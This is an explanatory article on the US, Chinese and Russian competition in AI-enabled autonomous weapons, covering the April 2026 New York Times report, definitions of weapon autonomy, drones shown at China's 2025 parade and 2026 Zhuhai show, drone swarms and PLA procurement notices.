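# The US, Chinese and Russian race in AI-backed weapons reported in April 2026

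## What the New York Times reported and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armies and navies have had a few such weapons since the 1980s, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming threats. Over the past few years, artificial intelligence (AI) and cheap drones have brought the same ability to offensive weapons, and the United States, China and Russia are now competing to build them.

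On 12 April 2026 the New York Times published "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race", an account of this competition by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano. The title plays on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Within two days other outlets had repeated the article's claims, some of them more crudely than the reporters had.

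### The claims and who made them

The Times's most widely repeated claim is that Pentagon officials concluded that "America's program for unmanned combat drones was lagging China's" after China showed a number of autonomous drones at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. (An unmanned combat aircraft is any armed aircraft with no crew aboard, from slow propeller drones to jets the size of a fighter.) *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a summary by the Turkish outlet Harici, says the reporters relied on three unnamed people in US defence and intelligence agencies. Agreement among three officials is good evidence that the Pentagon holds this view but weaker evidence that the view is correct, since a parade shows what a country has built and wants others to see, and officials who are asking Congress for money have some reason to stress a gap.

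The claim about Russia is narrower. US defence sources told the Times that Russia was "thought to be ahead in building facilities that could produce advanced drones" and was using the battlefield in Ukraine to test and refine them. A lead in production facilities would not necessarily mean that Russia's drones are better than American ones.

The reporters attributed China's strength to factories that can make autonomous weapons in numbers the Pentagon cannot match, and to a state that draws commercial technology companies into military research and procurement. They blamed the US disadvantage on a purchasing system built around long-established contractors and slow timetables. After the parade, US authorities urged domestic companies to speed up, and Anduril, a defence start-up, began producing an AI-supported drone three months ahead of schedule. The reporters' named sources included Emelia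 Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as CSET (2026) noted on its page about *Mutually Automated Destruction*.

The Times put the US request for autonomous systems at more than $13 billion. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a request of roughly $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for just one Pentagon body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million. Figures for American spending therefore depend heavily on the year and programmes they cover.

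The New York Times also listed Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran among the countries investing heavily in military AI, and France, Germany and Poland among those adding to their arsenals. It quoted Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping on the stakes. Putin said in 2017 that the nation that leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Xi, whose quote dated from 2024, has generally been less outspoken, though he has committed China to becoming the dominant AI power by 2030. Two days before the article appeared, Putin ordered the Russian government to draw up a national plan for AI and said that the technology was changing the whole Russian way of life, including defence.

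Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano wrote that it was unclear which nation was furthest ahead.

### How the claim changed in retelling

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, left that sentence out. Its version, which the aggregator Torre News reposted on 14 April as *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026), opens with the claim that the United States has fallen behind both rivals in developing AI-powered drones. Further down, RT quotes the Times's words about Russia, which concern facilities and do not support the opening claim. Gupta (2026), in *US falls behind Russia and China in AI drone race*, condensed the RT story into three sentences for the news app Inshorts and put the broad claim first, which would have made the mismatch harder for readers to notice.

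Harici put Russia and China ahead in its headline and opening sentence, and kept the reporters' caveat well down the page. It also presented the comparison as a formal determination by the US government, when the Times had described what some officials believed about China.

RT made a second, less obvious simplification when it described the new drones as able to identify targets, strike them and coordinate attacks "without human input". That phrase combines several abilities, and a given drone may have one without the others.

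### From remote control to full autonomy

To carry out an attack, a person or machine must find an object, identify it (as a tank rather than a tractor, for example), decide to attack it, and strike. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Software can take over any one of these steps and leave the rest to people, so it is useful to know which steps a weapon performs itself and whether and how a person can still intervene.

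A remotely controlled drone relies on people for nearly everything. Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a typical strike in Ukraine with one small drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The operation depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link or a hill blocks it, most such drones drift off course or crash.

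The smallest remedy is to automate the last part of the strike with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone after the operator's link is lost or released. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who formerly ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, described the Ukrainian version in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in March 2026. He said that the weapon still hits its target when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous if it steers or tracks by itself but attacks only a target that a person has picked. Many guided missiles have worked this way for years.

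The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, which corresponds roughly to the semi-autonomous category. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene, which the Pentagon calls full autonomy.

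One drone can operate at all three levels. Anduril's Altius can search an area, recognise targets and track them by itself. A crew might launch one to look for air-defence vehicles along a road.

With a person in the loop, the drone flies the route and its software marks a shape as a probable air-defence vehicle. An operator then sees the image and has a chance to notice if the shape is actually a fuel truck. The drone does not strike unless the operator approves.

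If the same operator is on the loop, the drone marks the same shape and begins its attack, and the operator may have only seconds to call it off. Unlike in the previous example, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. An operator who is watching several drones at once may not look at this one in time.

When humans are out of the loop, the crew sets the area and the type of target before launch and has no further part. The drone finds a vehicle, classifies it and hits it. No person sees the vehicle before the strike, so if it was a fuel truck, nobody finds out until afterwards.

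The airframe, camera and recognition software can be identical in all three cases. Noah Tan uses Anduril's Altius drone as an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person back in the loop. Tan writes that the drone could count as fully autonomous by some measures, but that its users reportedly operate it as a semi-autonomous one, by design and procedure. An observer therefore can't tell a drone's level of autonomy from its appearance.

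Jamming can change the level at which a drone operates. When the link fails, a drone that needs approval has to abandon its attack, and a supervised drone loses its supervisor. People choose the settings that determine what either drone does next before launch, and heavy jamming gives commanders a reason to choose ones that let the drone continue.

### Weapons and the software that recommends targets

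Much of the military AI in the news does not fly or fire. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown who also advised the Pentagon on these questions, separate three stages of war in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026. First, leaders decide to begin an operation. Commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack, and some armed forces use targeting software at this stage to analyse intelligence and recommend targets and weapons to a person. Only after a person has accepted a target does an operator use a weapon against it, and that weapon may have any degree of autonomy or none. On this account, a program such as Maven, which US forces used in the Iran war, is not a weapon, even if many strikes begin with its recommendations.

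Bondar and Mande want to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select targets and direct force against them by itself. They point out that the Pentagon's own test depends on who selects and engages the target and does not specify what form the selecting system takes. A drone that attacks only the coordinates it receives looks semi-autonomous. But if a program picked the coordinates and sent them without a person in between, no human chose the target, and a definition applied only to the drone would miss this.

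Their argument about the test is sound, but it concerns software they expect soon, while Horowitz and Kahn are describing what armed forces do now. The older distinction works as long as someone really makes a decision after the recommendation and before the strike. Approving strikes by reflex would still satisfy the definition but defeat its purpose.

### Why the definitions remain disputed

Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, though people want it to be a yes-or-no property. Without an agreed scale, two people can use the same term and picture anything from a cruise missile that navigates without GPS to a film robot that chooses whom to kill. The technology's long history adds to the confusion. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. promised that his light-chasing "electric dog" would lead to self-guiding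 torpedoes. American bombs in the Vietnam War steered themselves onto bridges that people had picked out. Since the 1980s the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Little of this used AI in the current sense, and the software in today's weapons is mostly built for one job. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear use yet inside a weapon for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

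Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, says none do yet, because people still take part somewhere along the kill chain. Tan names two examples, the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself and so arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, and the Russian V2U, which reportedly chooses its own targets. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but in the same paragraph they say Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U. Most of this disagreement is over the definition. If any human involvement disqualifies a weapon, almost nothing will ever qualify, because even launching it counts as involvement. The Pentagon's definition considers only what a weapon does after it is activated,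 and by that standard the first examples are more than thirty years old.

The facts are sometimes also in dispute. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Wreckage would not settle the dispute, because the same drone can fly autonomously or under an operator's control.

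The American definitions also have a grey area. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that sends drones after such a formation twenty minutes after spotting it, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are still attacking the group a person chose. The Pentagon has not specified how tightly an operator must define a group, and the looser the definition, the closer a semi-autonomous weapon comes to an autonomous one.

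These ambiguities contributed to the Pentagon's public break with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", while the government used "autonomous weapon systems". Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he had no problem with Anthropic's position, only with the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what it means. In diplomacy, the main difficulty has been the term "meaningful human control", which many governments want to use as the standard for separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock.

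Negotiators have recently come closer to a shared description. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems under a UN treaty on conventional arms. Its draft, *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand, so the Altius crew's choice of air-defence vehicles in the example would not exempt their weapon. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to call the result a characterisation and say that a definition is still to come.

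## The combat drones shown in Beijing in September 2025

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since its victory over Japan. After the parade, Pentagon officials concluded that the US drone programme was behind. Trucks carried unmanned aircraft in formation past Tiananmen Square, including six fixed-wing combat drones. Chen's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* describes their order. A GJ-11 stealth drone and a drone of the Wing Loong family travelled in the centre. Two drone wingmen, unmanned jets meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, came at the front on either side, and two larger jets that look like fighters without cockpits came behind them.

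*China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025), a caption of a few lines from the state broadcaster CGTN, lists the types of weapons and states that they can "automatically coordinate with one another". It gives no model names or measurements, so most of what outsiders believe about the new aircraft comes from people studying pictures.

### The six aircraft

The GJ-11 is a flying wing, an aircraft with no tail, and its smooth shape reflects little radar energy back. Its engine draws air through an opening on its back, and it carries its weapons in bays in the belly. Analysts expect it to evade air defences, bomb ground targets and gather intelligence. A cruder prototype flew in 2013, and China paraded a mock-up of the refined version in 2019. The aircraft on the truck in 2025 was also a mock-up, according to *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025),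 an article on the American defence news site TWZ. But satellite images show three GJ-11s at Shigatse Air Base in Tibet between 6 August and 5 September, so China already had real ones at the time of the parade.

Accounts differ on which version the parade included. *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dates the public debut of the GJ-21, the naval version, to the parade. Outside accounts from the time call the flying wing in the air formation a GJ-11.

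The Wing Loong type is the least novel of the six. It is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft for long surveillance flights and strikes, comparable to the American MQ-9 Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* notes that nobody expects a drone of this class to escort crewed fighters.

The drone wingmen are single-engine jets with V-shaped tails and an air intake on top. One has swept wings and looks much like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a drone made by the American company Kratos. The other has diamond-shaped wings. The Aviationist's *China’s New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025) infers that the Valkyrie lookalike would carry a large load of missiles and fire them at targets that other aircraft had found, because it has a bulky body and what may be doors in its side. This is a reasonable guess from its proportions.

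China-watchers call the two largest aircraft Type A and Type B. Chinese announcers described both as "unmanned air dominance planes", which implies that they are meant to fight other aircraft. Neither has a tail. Type B has a sensor under its nose like the one the F-35 fighter uses to find targets, and its intakes have a shape common on supersonic fighters. Type A is slimmer, lacks the sensor, and has wings that appear to fold, which suggests a role at sea. But it seems to have neither the tail hook nor the reinforced landing gear of a carrier aircraft, according to Kadidal (2025) in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, an analysis for the defence intelligence company Janes.

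Kadidal estimates that Type B is about 18 metres long with a wingspan of 11.7 metres. Type A appears shorter but has a wider span of almost 13 metres. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) compares Type B in size with the J-10, a medium-weight crewed fighter, and judges Type B very likely to be supersonic. TWZ could not tell whether Type B would accompany crewed fighters, take orders from a ground station or attack other aircraft with some independence.

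### How analysts read a parade

Crews assemble the vehicles and rehearse for months before a parade, and satellites and passers-by photograph them. In 2025 the new drones first appeared in such photographs, several of them under tarpaulins. Comparing the photographs with the parade shows what the organisers held back. Kadidal reports that China transported another drone, the GJ-X, to Beijing but did not display it. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, photographs on social media had suggested two to four more wingman designs than the public eventually saw.

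Analysts can also measure an aircraft from a satellite image, which has a known scale, by counting the pixels from nose to tail. If each pixel covers half a metre, misplacing both ends by one pixel can change the result by a metre, a small error for an aircraft 18 metres long. The comparison with the J-10 came from a rough measurement that an analyst made this way and posted on the day of the parade.

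Inferring performance from shape is less reliable. Engine intakes and nozzles give some indication of speed, and large belly doors probably indicate weapons bays. Observers disagree even on whether a bay is present. The Aviationist could see no bay doors on the diamond-winged wingman, while Kadidal judged that all four new jets appeared to have an internal bay.

The new drones carried serial numbers, which identify the unit a Chinese military aircraft belongs to. Kadidal matches the numbers to a drone unit at Hotan, an air base in Xinjiang where China tests new aircraft, and believes this unit reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. TWZ assigns the same range of numbers to an air force brigade under the Western Theater Command, one of China's regional commands. The two accounts conflict on the chain of command,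 but both suggest that the aircraft had some link with a real unit.

Two weeks before the parade, Major General Wu Zeke, one of its organisers, told reporters that all the equipment would be domestically made and on active duty. At least one of the aircraft carried on the trucks was a mock-up, so the statement can't be literally true of every object shown. It might still be true that every type of aircraft shown was in service, or the statement might be a slogan with exceptions.

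The drones were carried on trucks, so the parade did not show whether they could fly, and Chinese parades have regularly included mock-ups. TWZ thought Types A and B were probably real airframes because photographs show wiring, piping and, on Type A, an access panel left open, details a model-maker would have little reason to add. But a real airframe could still be an unfinished prototype or one used only for ground tests.

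Autonomy is even harder to judge from photographs, as the example of Anduril's Altius showed. The phrase "automatically coordinate" in the official caption could mean either that the drones keep their distance from one another in flight or that they divide up targets among themselves.

### Mass production or limited testing

Two specialists who watched the parade reached different conclusions about how far along the wingmen were.

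Two days after the parade, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) published *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, in which Aita (2025) argued that one of the drones was probably entering mass production. The Chinese firm CASC had been showing models of a stealthy wingman called the FH-97 since 2021, and Aita thought the parade drone looked like a redesign with a single intake on top. Officials had promised to show only active-duty equipment, so Aita concluded that the drone was more than a prototype. Many Western analysts had estimated in 2024 that the FH-97 would not be in wide use before 2029.

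Aita also pointed to the J-20S, a two-seat stealth fighter that flew over the same parade. He describes AI helping the person in the rear seat process information and direct several drones, which fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace. He expects China to prioritize numbers over quality to gain control of nearby skies early in a war.

The argument for mass production depends heavily on Wu's promise. Aita acknowledges this by making the conclusion conditional on taking the Chinese explanations at face value. Engineers may still be changing the design, which would explain equally well why a series of trade-show models was followed by a new shape on a truck.

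J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, a US think tank attached to the Air & Space Forces Association, was more cautious. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the serial numbers might mean the drones were operational, or at least that a brigade had them for test and evaluation. He thought small numbers were probably available for testing or training, and saw no sign that the front-line units facing Taiwan and the South China Sea had them.

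Later evidence fits this reading better. In November 2026 Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator whom state media often quote, told Global Times that wingmen with AI advanced enough to accompany crewed fighters in air combat were still under development. His statement covered only these advanced wingmen, so simpler ones could already be in production, though a commentator in the state press would have had strong reason to mention a finished one.

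Dahm also regarded the parade as a message, saying the PLA was showing "exactly what they want us to see". The message to Chinese viewers was that the Communist Party controls a strong army; to neighbouring countries, that China can defend its territory and interests; and to the wider world, that China can challenge the United States and lead an alternative order. General Kevin Schneider, who commands US air forces in the Pacific, had also said before the parade that its main purpose was messaging.

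A parade meant to send a message can still accurately show what a country is building. The GJ-11 is the best precedent, because China really was building the aircraft when it showed a mock-up in 2019. The air force did not publish pictures of the actual aircraft until six years later.

### The GJ-11 and its naval version after the parade

Those pictures appeared on 11 November 2025 in a film for the air force's 76th anniversary. CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) describes a drone named "Xuanlong-08" leaving a hangar and taking off in formation with two J-20 stealth fighters. TWZ also identified a J-16D, a crewed jet that jams enemy radar, flying beside the drone.

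Chinese state media treat the film as the announcement that the GJ-11 had entered service. TWZ replied that a video alone can't establish this, but thought the drone was close to operational use, if not already in it. The formation proves that the drone flies and that its controllers trust it near valuable fighters, but not that the fighter crews were directing it, since the crewed jets could have taken up positions around a drone flown from the ground.

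Stronger evidence came on 9 November 2026, when state television broadcast close-up footage of the GJ-11 and reported that it had hit its target with the first shot in its first live-fire strike mission. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) names two of the operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, who had retrained on the drone in five months. Another commentator, Zhang Xuefeng, argued that the hit showed the aircraft was combat-capable. One hit in training, reported by the weapon's owner, is weak evidence for that, but it does show that the GJ-11 can release a live weapon, which parades and formation flights could not.

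There are also modest signs of serial production. Besides the three aircraft in Tibet, satellites photographed two at the Malan test base in July 2024, and the air force now has a training course for operators. This evidence does not show how many GJ-11s China builds. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV*, considers the aircraft a high-end design rather than an expendable one, and Zhang puts its takeoff weight at over 10 tonnes. An air force would normally buy fewer aircraft of this kind than cheap wingman drones.

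The naval GJ-21 went through a similar sequence in a single year. Photographs of one in flight with its tail hook down circulated at the start of November 2025. The Aviationist (2026) reported that a mock-up appeared in January 2026 aboard the Sichuan, a new amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult. On 30 October 2026, Xinhua quoted an unnamed navy source as saying that the GJ-21 had taken off from the ship and landed on it (*China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing*, 2026). *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD* (Satam, 2026) treated this as a claim by the Chinese navy. The claim is plausible because the drone had already flown and the ship has the equipment to launch and catch it.

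### New aircraft at the Zhuhai air show

China's largest arms exhibition, in the southern city of Zhuhai, was due to run from 7 to 13 December 2026. The aircraft had arrived several days earlier, so the first reports appeared before the show opened. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) says the show aims to impress audiences at home and abroad and win exports, so manufacturers' figures should be read with the same caution as a parade commentary.

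One of the parade wingmen is at the site. Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, reports that it has a V-shaped tail and a top intake and that China has still not disclosed its name. A second stealth drone at the site was new to the public. The commentator Fu Qianshao saw no weapons bay in its belly and no windows for cameras, and suggested that, although it looks like a wingman, it might even be a target for air defence crews to practise on.

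The FH-97A, the aircraft Aita had expected to see in Beijing, has also appeared at Zhuhai in what appears to be a full-size airframe. Newdick (2026), in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, points to photographs of it taking off from a runway. It resembles a drone that lay under a tarpaulin before the parade, but Newdick says nobody has established whether they are the same. The FH-97A has two engine nozzles, which counts against a match with either wingman in the parade, since Kadidal described both as single-engine jets.

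The CH-7 is a flying wing for high-altitude reconnaissance. It spans about 27 metres, far more than Type A or B, but state media put its maximum takeoff weight at only eight tonnes. An engineer on the project told Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, that it can fly for 16 hours, find targets for long-range missiles and eventually carry munitions itself. Its maker says it first flew in December 2025, but unofficial footage of a CH-7 in the air had circulated the month before. State media reported that the aircraft on display is a flyable prototype, but Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, could not confirm this.

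The CH-9, from the same manufacturer, is a more conventional propeller aircraft. It weighs up to five tonnes at takeoff and carries 490 kilograms of weapons on nine mountings under its wings. The manufacturer offers versions for land attack, sea patrol and air combat. Deng (2026), in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, also mentions two low-cost drones that the company designed for mass production.

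Only models of the light dual-mode fighter have been shown publicly. The state aircraft company AVIC proposes to build crewed and unmanned versions of one stealthy jet, with a top speed of Mach 1.5 and internal space for about 600 kilograms of weapons. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026), Fu says that both versions could be built on the same production line and that a pilot flying the crewed version might command several unmanned ones. The unmanned version would have more room for fuel because it needs no cockpit. It would also cost about as much as a fighter without a cockpit, so it would not be a cheap wingman.

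### What has flown, what is in service and how autonomous it is

This table runs roughly from the aircraft with the most public evidence behind them to those with the least.

| Aircraft | Shown | Flown | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | Beijing, as a mock-up | Yes, in official film | Yes, according to state media |
| Wing Loong type | Beijing | Yes | Probably; state media describe a larger relative, the GJ-3A, as supporting other forces |
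| GJ-21 | Beijing, according to Global Times | Yes, in photographs; from a ship, according to the navy | Not announced |
| CH-7 | Zhuhai | Yes | Unclear; the maker calls it ready for reconnaissance |
| FH-97A | Zhuhai | Yes, in photographs | Not established |
| CH-9 | Zhuhai | Probably; the maker calls the aircraft on show operational | Unclear |
| The two parade wingmen | Beijing, one also at Zhuhai | Not seen flying by the time of the parade | Probably with a test unit |
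| Types A and B | Beijing | Not seen flying by the time of the parade | Probably with a test unit |
| Light dual-mode fighter | Zhuhai, as models | No | No |

The two rows on the newest parade aircraft may be out of date. Newdick writes that other Chinese drone wingmen are now flying as well, but does not name them.

The New York Times described the parade aircraft as autonomous drones. The public evidence that they are autonomous is mainly the caption about automatic coordination and state media predictions that the more advanced drones will be able to strike without human guidance. US intelligence agencies may know more.

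The best evidence concerns the GJ-11, and it suggests human control. State television reported that operators direct the whole flight from a cabin on the ground, sending instructions to adjust the aircraft's position as conditions change. A crew also carried out the live-fire hit. Training sessions in the cabin usually last more than six hours, and a transport plane can carry the cabin to the front. An aircraft that chose its own targets would have little need for this arrangement, although the broadcaster was celebrating the operators and may have understated what the software does.

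The known automation in the GJ-21 is for flying. Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* (2026) stresses the systems that help it land on a moving deck. Landing on a ship is among the hardest things a pilot does, but a drone that can do it alone cannot necessarily pick a target. A person appears to direct the attack in the J-20S too, since the state newspaper China Daily has said that the second crew member guides unmanned aircraft to hit enemy targets.

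The FH-97A comes closest to an autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer says it can detect and engage targets by itself once a human operator has authorised the action. This wording does not make clear whether the operator approves a specific target or a search for anything that fits a description, so the drone could be semi-autonomous or autonomous.

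## China's drone swarms and what its army is buying

Two unnamed US officials told the New York Times that China is developing systems that would let dozens of autonomous drones coordinate attacks "without human input". Good public evidence shows that China can launch dozens of drones together. The evidence that these drones coordinate with one another comes mostly from Chinese state media and manufacturers, and there is little evidence that they could attack without human involvement.

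### How a swarm differs from a light show

At a drone light show, a computer plans every drone's path before take-off, and each drone follows its own timetable. If one fails, its point of light goes missing and the others carry on.

The drones in a swarm share information and divide tasks among themselves while they fly. When one spots a vehicle, it sends the location to the others, and software works out which drone should respond. The software also has to adapt when a drone is lost. A specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief said another drone could take its place, or the group could treat the loss as a sign of air defences and send some drones to draw fire while the rest slip past. PBS's *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race* notes that some drones could switch objectives mid-mission because of earlier programming, without a direct order. People would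 still have decided beforehand which changes to allow.

Suppose a person has approved three targets and launched four drones. This table gives the flying time in minutes from each drone to each target.

| Drone | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The software has to cover all three targets with the least total flying time. Sending drone A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3 takes 11 minutes in total and leaves D in reserve. A is very close to target 1, but sending it there would raise the total to at least 12 minutes.

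Then B crashes just after launch. If D takes over B's target and the others keep theirs, the total rises to 16 minutes. The software can cut this to 12 minutes by also redirecting A, which was flying normally. A switches to target 1, D takes target 2 and C continues to target 3.

An ordinary computer can solve this kind of problem for hundreds of drones. Making sure every drone has the same information is harder. If jamming had cut A off at the start, the other drones might have counted it as lost and sent D to target 2, while A, which could not receive the change, flew there too.

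In this example, the software only assigns drones to targets that a person chose, so the drones are semi-autonomous weapons. They would be autonomous if they also added targets to the table themselves. The phrase "coordinate attacks" fits both cases.

### Demonstrations from 2016 to 2026

At the 2016 Zhuhai air show, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. A separate animated film showed the drones destroying a missile launcher. The flight does not prove that the drones used AI, because a fixed script can also keep 67 drones in formation.

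Chinese researchers have drawn this distinction themselves. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a survey of Chinese military writing for the American research organisation CNA, cites an article from a state shipbuilder's journal. According to the article, Chinese work before 2021 concentrated on controlling large formations, while the United States had moved on to research aimed directly at combat missions.

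The state electronics company CETC ran the most substantial tests that Ditter describes. In a test reported in 2020, it released drones from a helicopter and used a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones. A Nanjing research institute reported that the drones changed formation, watched the ground and carried out precision strikes. In May 2021 state television showed a CETC launcher for up to 200 drones. Wang Mingliang, a senior colonel who teaches at the Air Force Command College, called this test a very important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that China did not yet have one.

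At the 2024 Zhuhai show, the arms manufacturer Norinco presented a system in which AI controlled an entire brigade of armoured vehicles and drones. This was a concept shown at a trade fair, and the Times does not describe troops using it in an exercise. The state aircraft company AVIC showed Jiutian, a jet-powered drone meant to release dozens of smaller drones in flight. The Times gives its weight as 16 tons, while Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* gives 10 metric tons. Chinese sources say Jiutian could coordinate 100 small drones, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Displaying the aircraft on the ground doesn't confirm that number or show that the small drones would cooperate after their release.

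In March 2026 Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas. One launcher carries 48 drones, and one command vehicle or post can coordinate 96. According to We Are The Mighty's *China’s Atlas system*, the broadcaster compared the operator to someone who controls the wind instead of each individual kite. Earlier in the year, the broadcaster had said that one person could control more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles, and that an anti-jamming algorithm would let the drones continue after losing contact with the operator. This was reported in *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* on 3DTested, a minor technology site. The claim is the closest Chinese official media have come to what the US officials described, but it leaves unclear whether the drones would attack or only keep flying and searching.

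ISW also sees the conversion of more than 200 retired J-6 fighters into attack drones as a sign of China's interest in swarms. The aircraft reportedly have automatic flight control, which would let them arrive in large numbers but would not by itself let them share information or divide up targets.

The newest system is an upgraded version of Hongshan, software for managing groups of unmanned vehicles. Its developer belongs to the state space company CASC, which also makes the FH-97A drone wingman. The original version accompanied demonstrations of coordinated drone flights at Zhuhai in 2024. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the upgrade can connect drones, ground vehicles and boats, combine the intelligence they gather and generate strike plans. The company says it is comparable to foreign systems and better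 in some areas.

For the December 2026 show, the company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. If this works, it will demonstrate a fast long-distance link with a person at one end. The company planned to simulate the rest of the operation, from reconnaissance to assessing the results. The commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that the remote equipment must be able to make some decisions itself to compensate for delays in the satellite link.

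Nearly all these accounts mention an operator, but none makes clear what the operator has to approve. Research seems to be moving towards less supervision. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, which summarises an article in The Diplomat, describes work by PLA-linked researchers on lethal swarms for fighting in cities, with AI making battlefield decisions under minimal human oversight. This makes the officials' claim plausible, since they described only what China is developing.

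Drone swarms also tend to be larger in demonstrations than in military use. The Ukrainian company Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones and had tested it with 25, but a typical mission used three, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*.

### What the PLA wants swarms for

Much of the Chinese writing that Ditter surveys concerns an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Swarms could scout the coast, jam radars, mislead defenders and guide long-range fire. Chinese authors also consider how many drones it would take to overwhelm a ship's defences. One article cites American simulations in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to wear down air defences on Taiwan or at US bases, which would make Chinese missiles harder to intercept.

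A US Air Force report covered by The Washington Times (2025) divides the PLA's ideas for using drones into three types. In "goose flock" warfare, drones with several functions carry out reconnaissance, jamming and strikes in sequence. In "bee swarm" warfare, many drones attack at once under decentralised control. The third type is "mothership" warfare, a term that fits Jiutian.

### What the PLA's tenders ask for

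Tenders are notices in which a military unit describes what it needs and invites companies to bid, so they have a more practical purpose than a parade or an air show. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, examined more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers used keywords and a language model to find AI-related documents in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated them and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large portion themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data collection and specialised hardware, so the total is much larger than the number of AI weapons the PLA might be seeking. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

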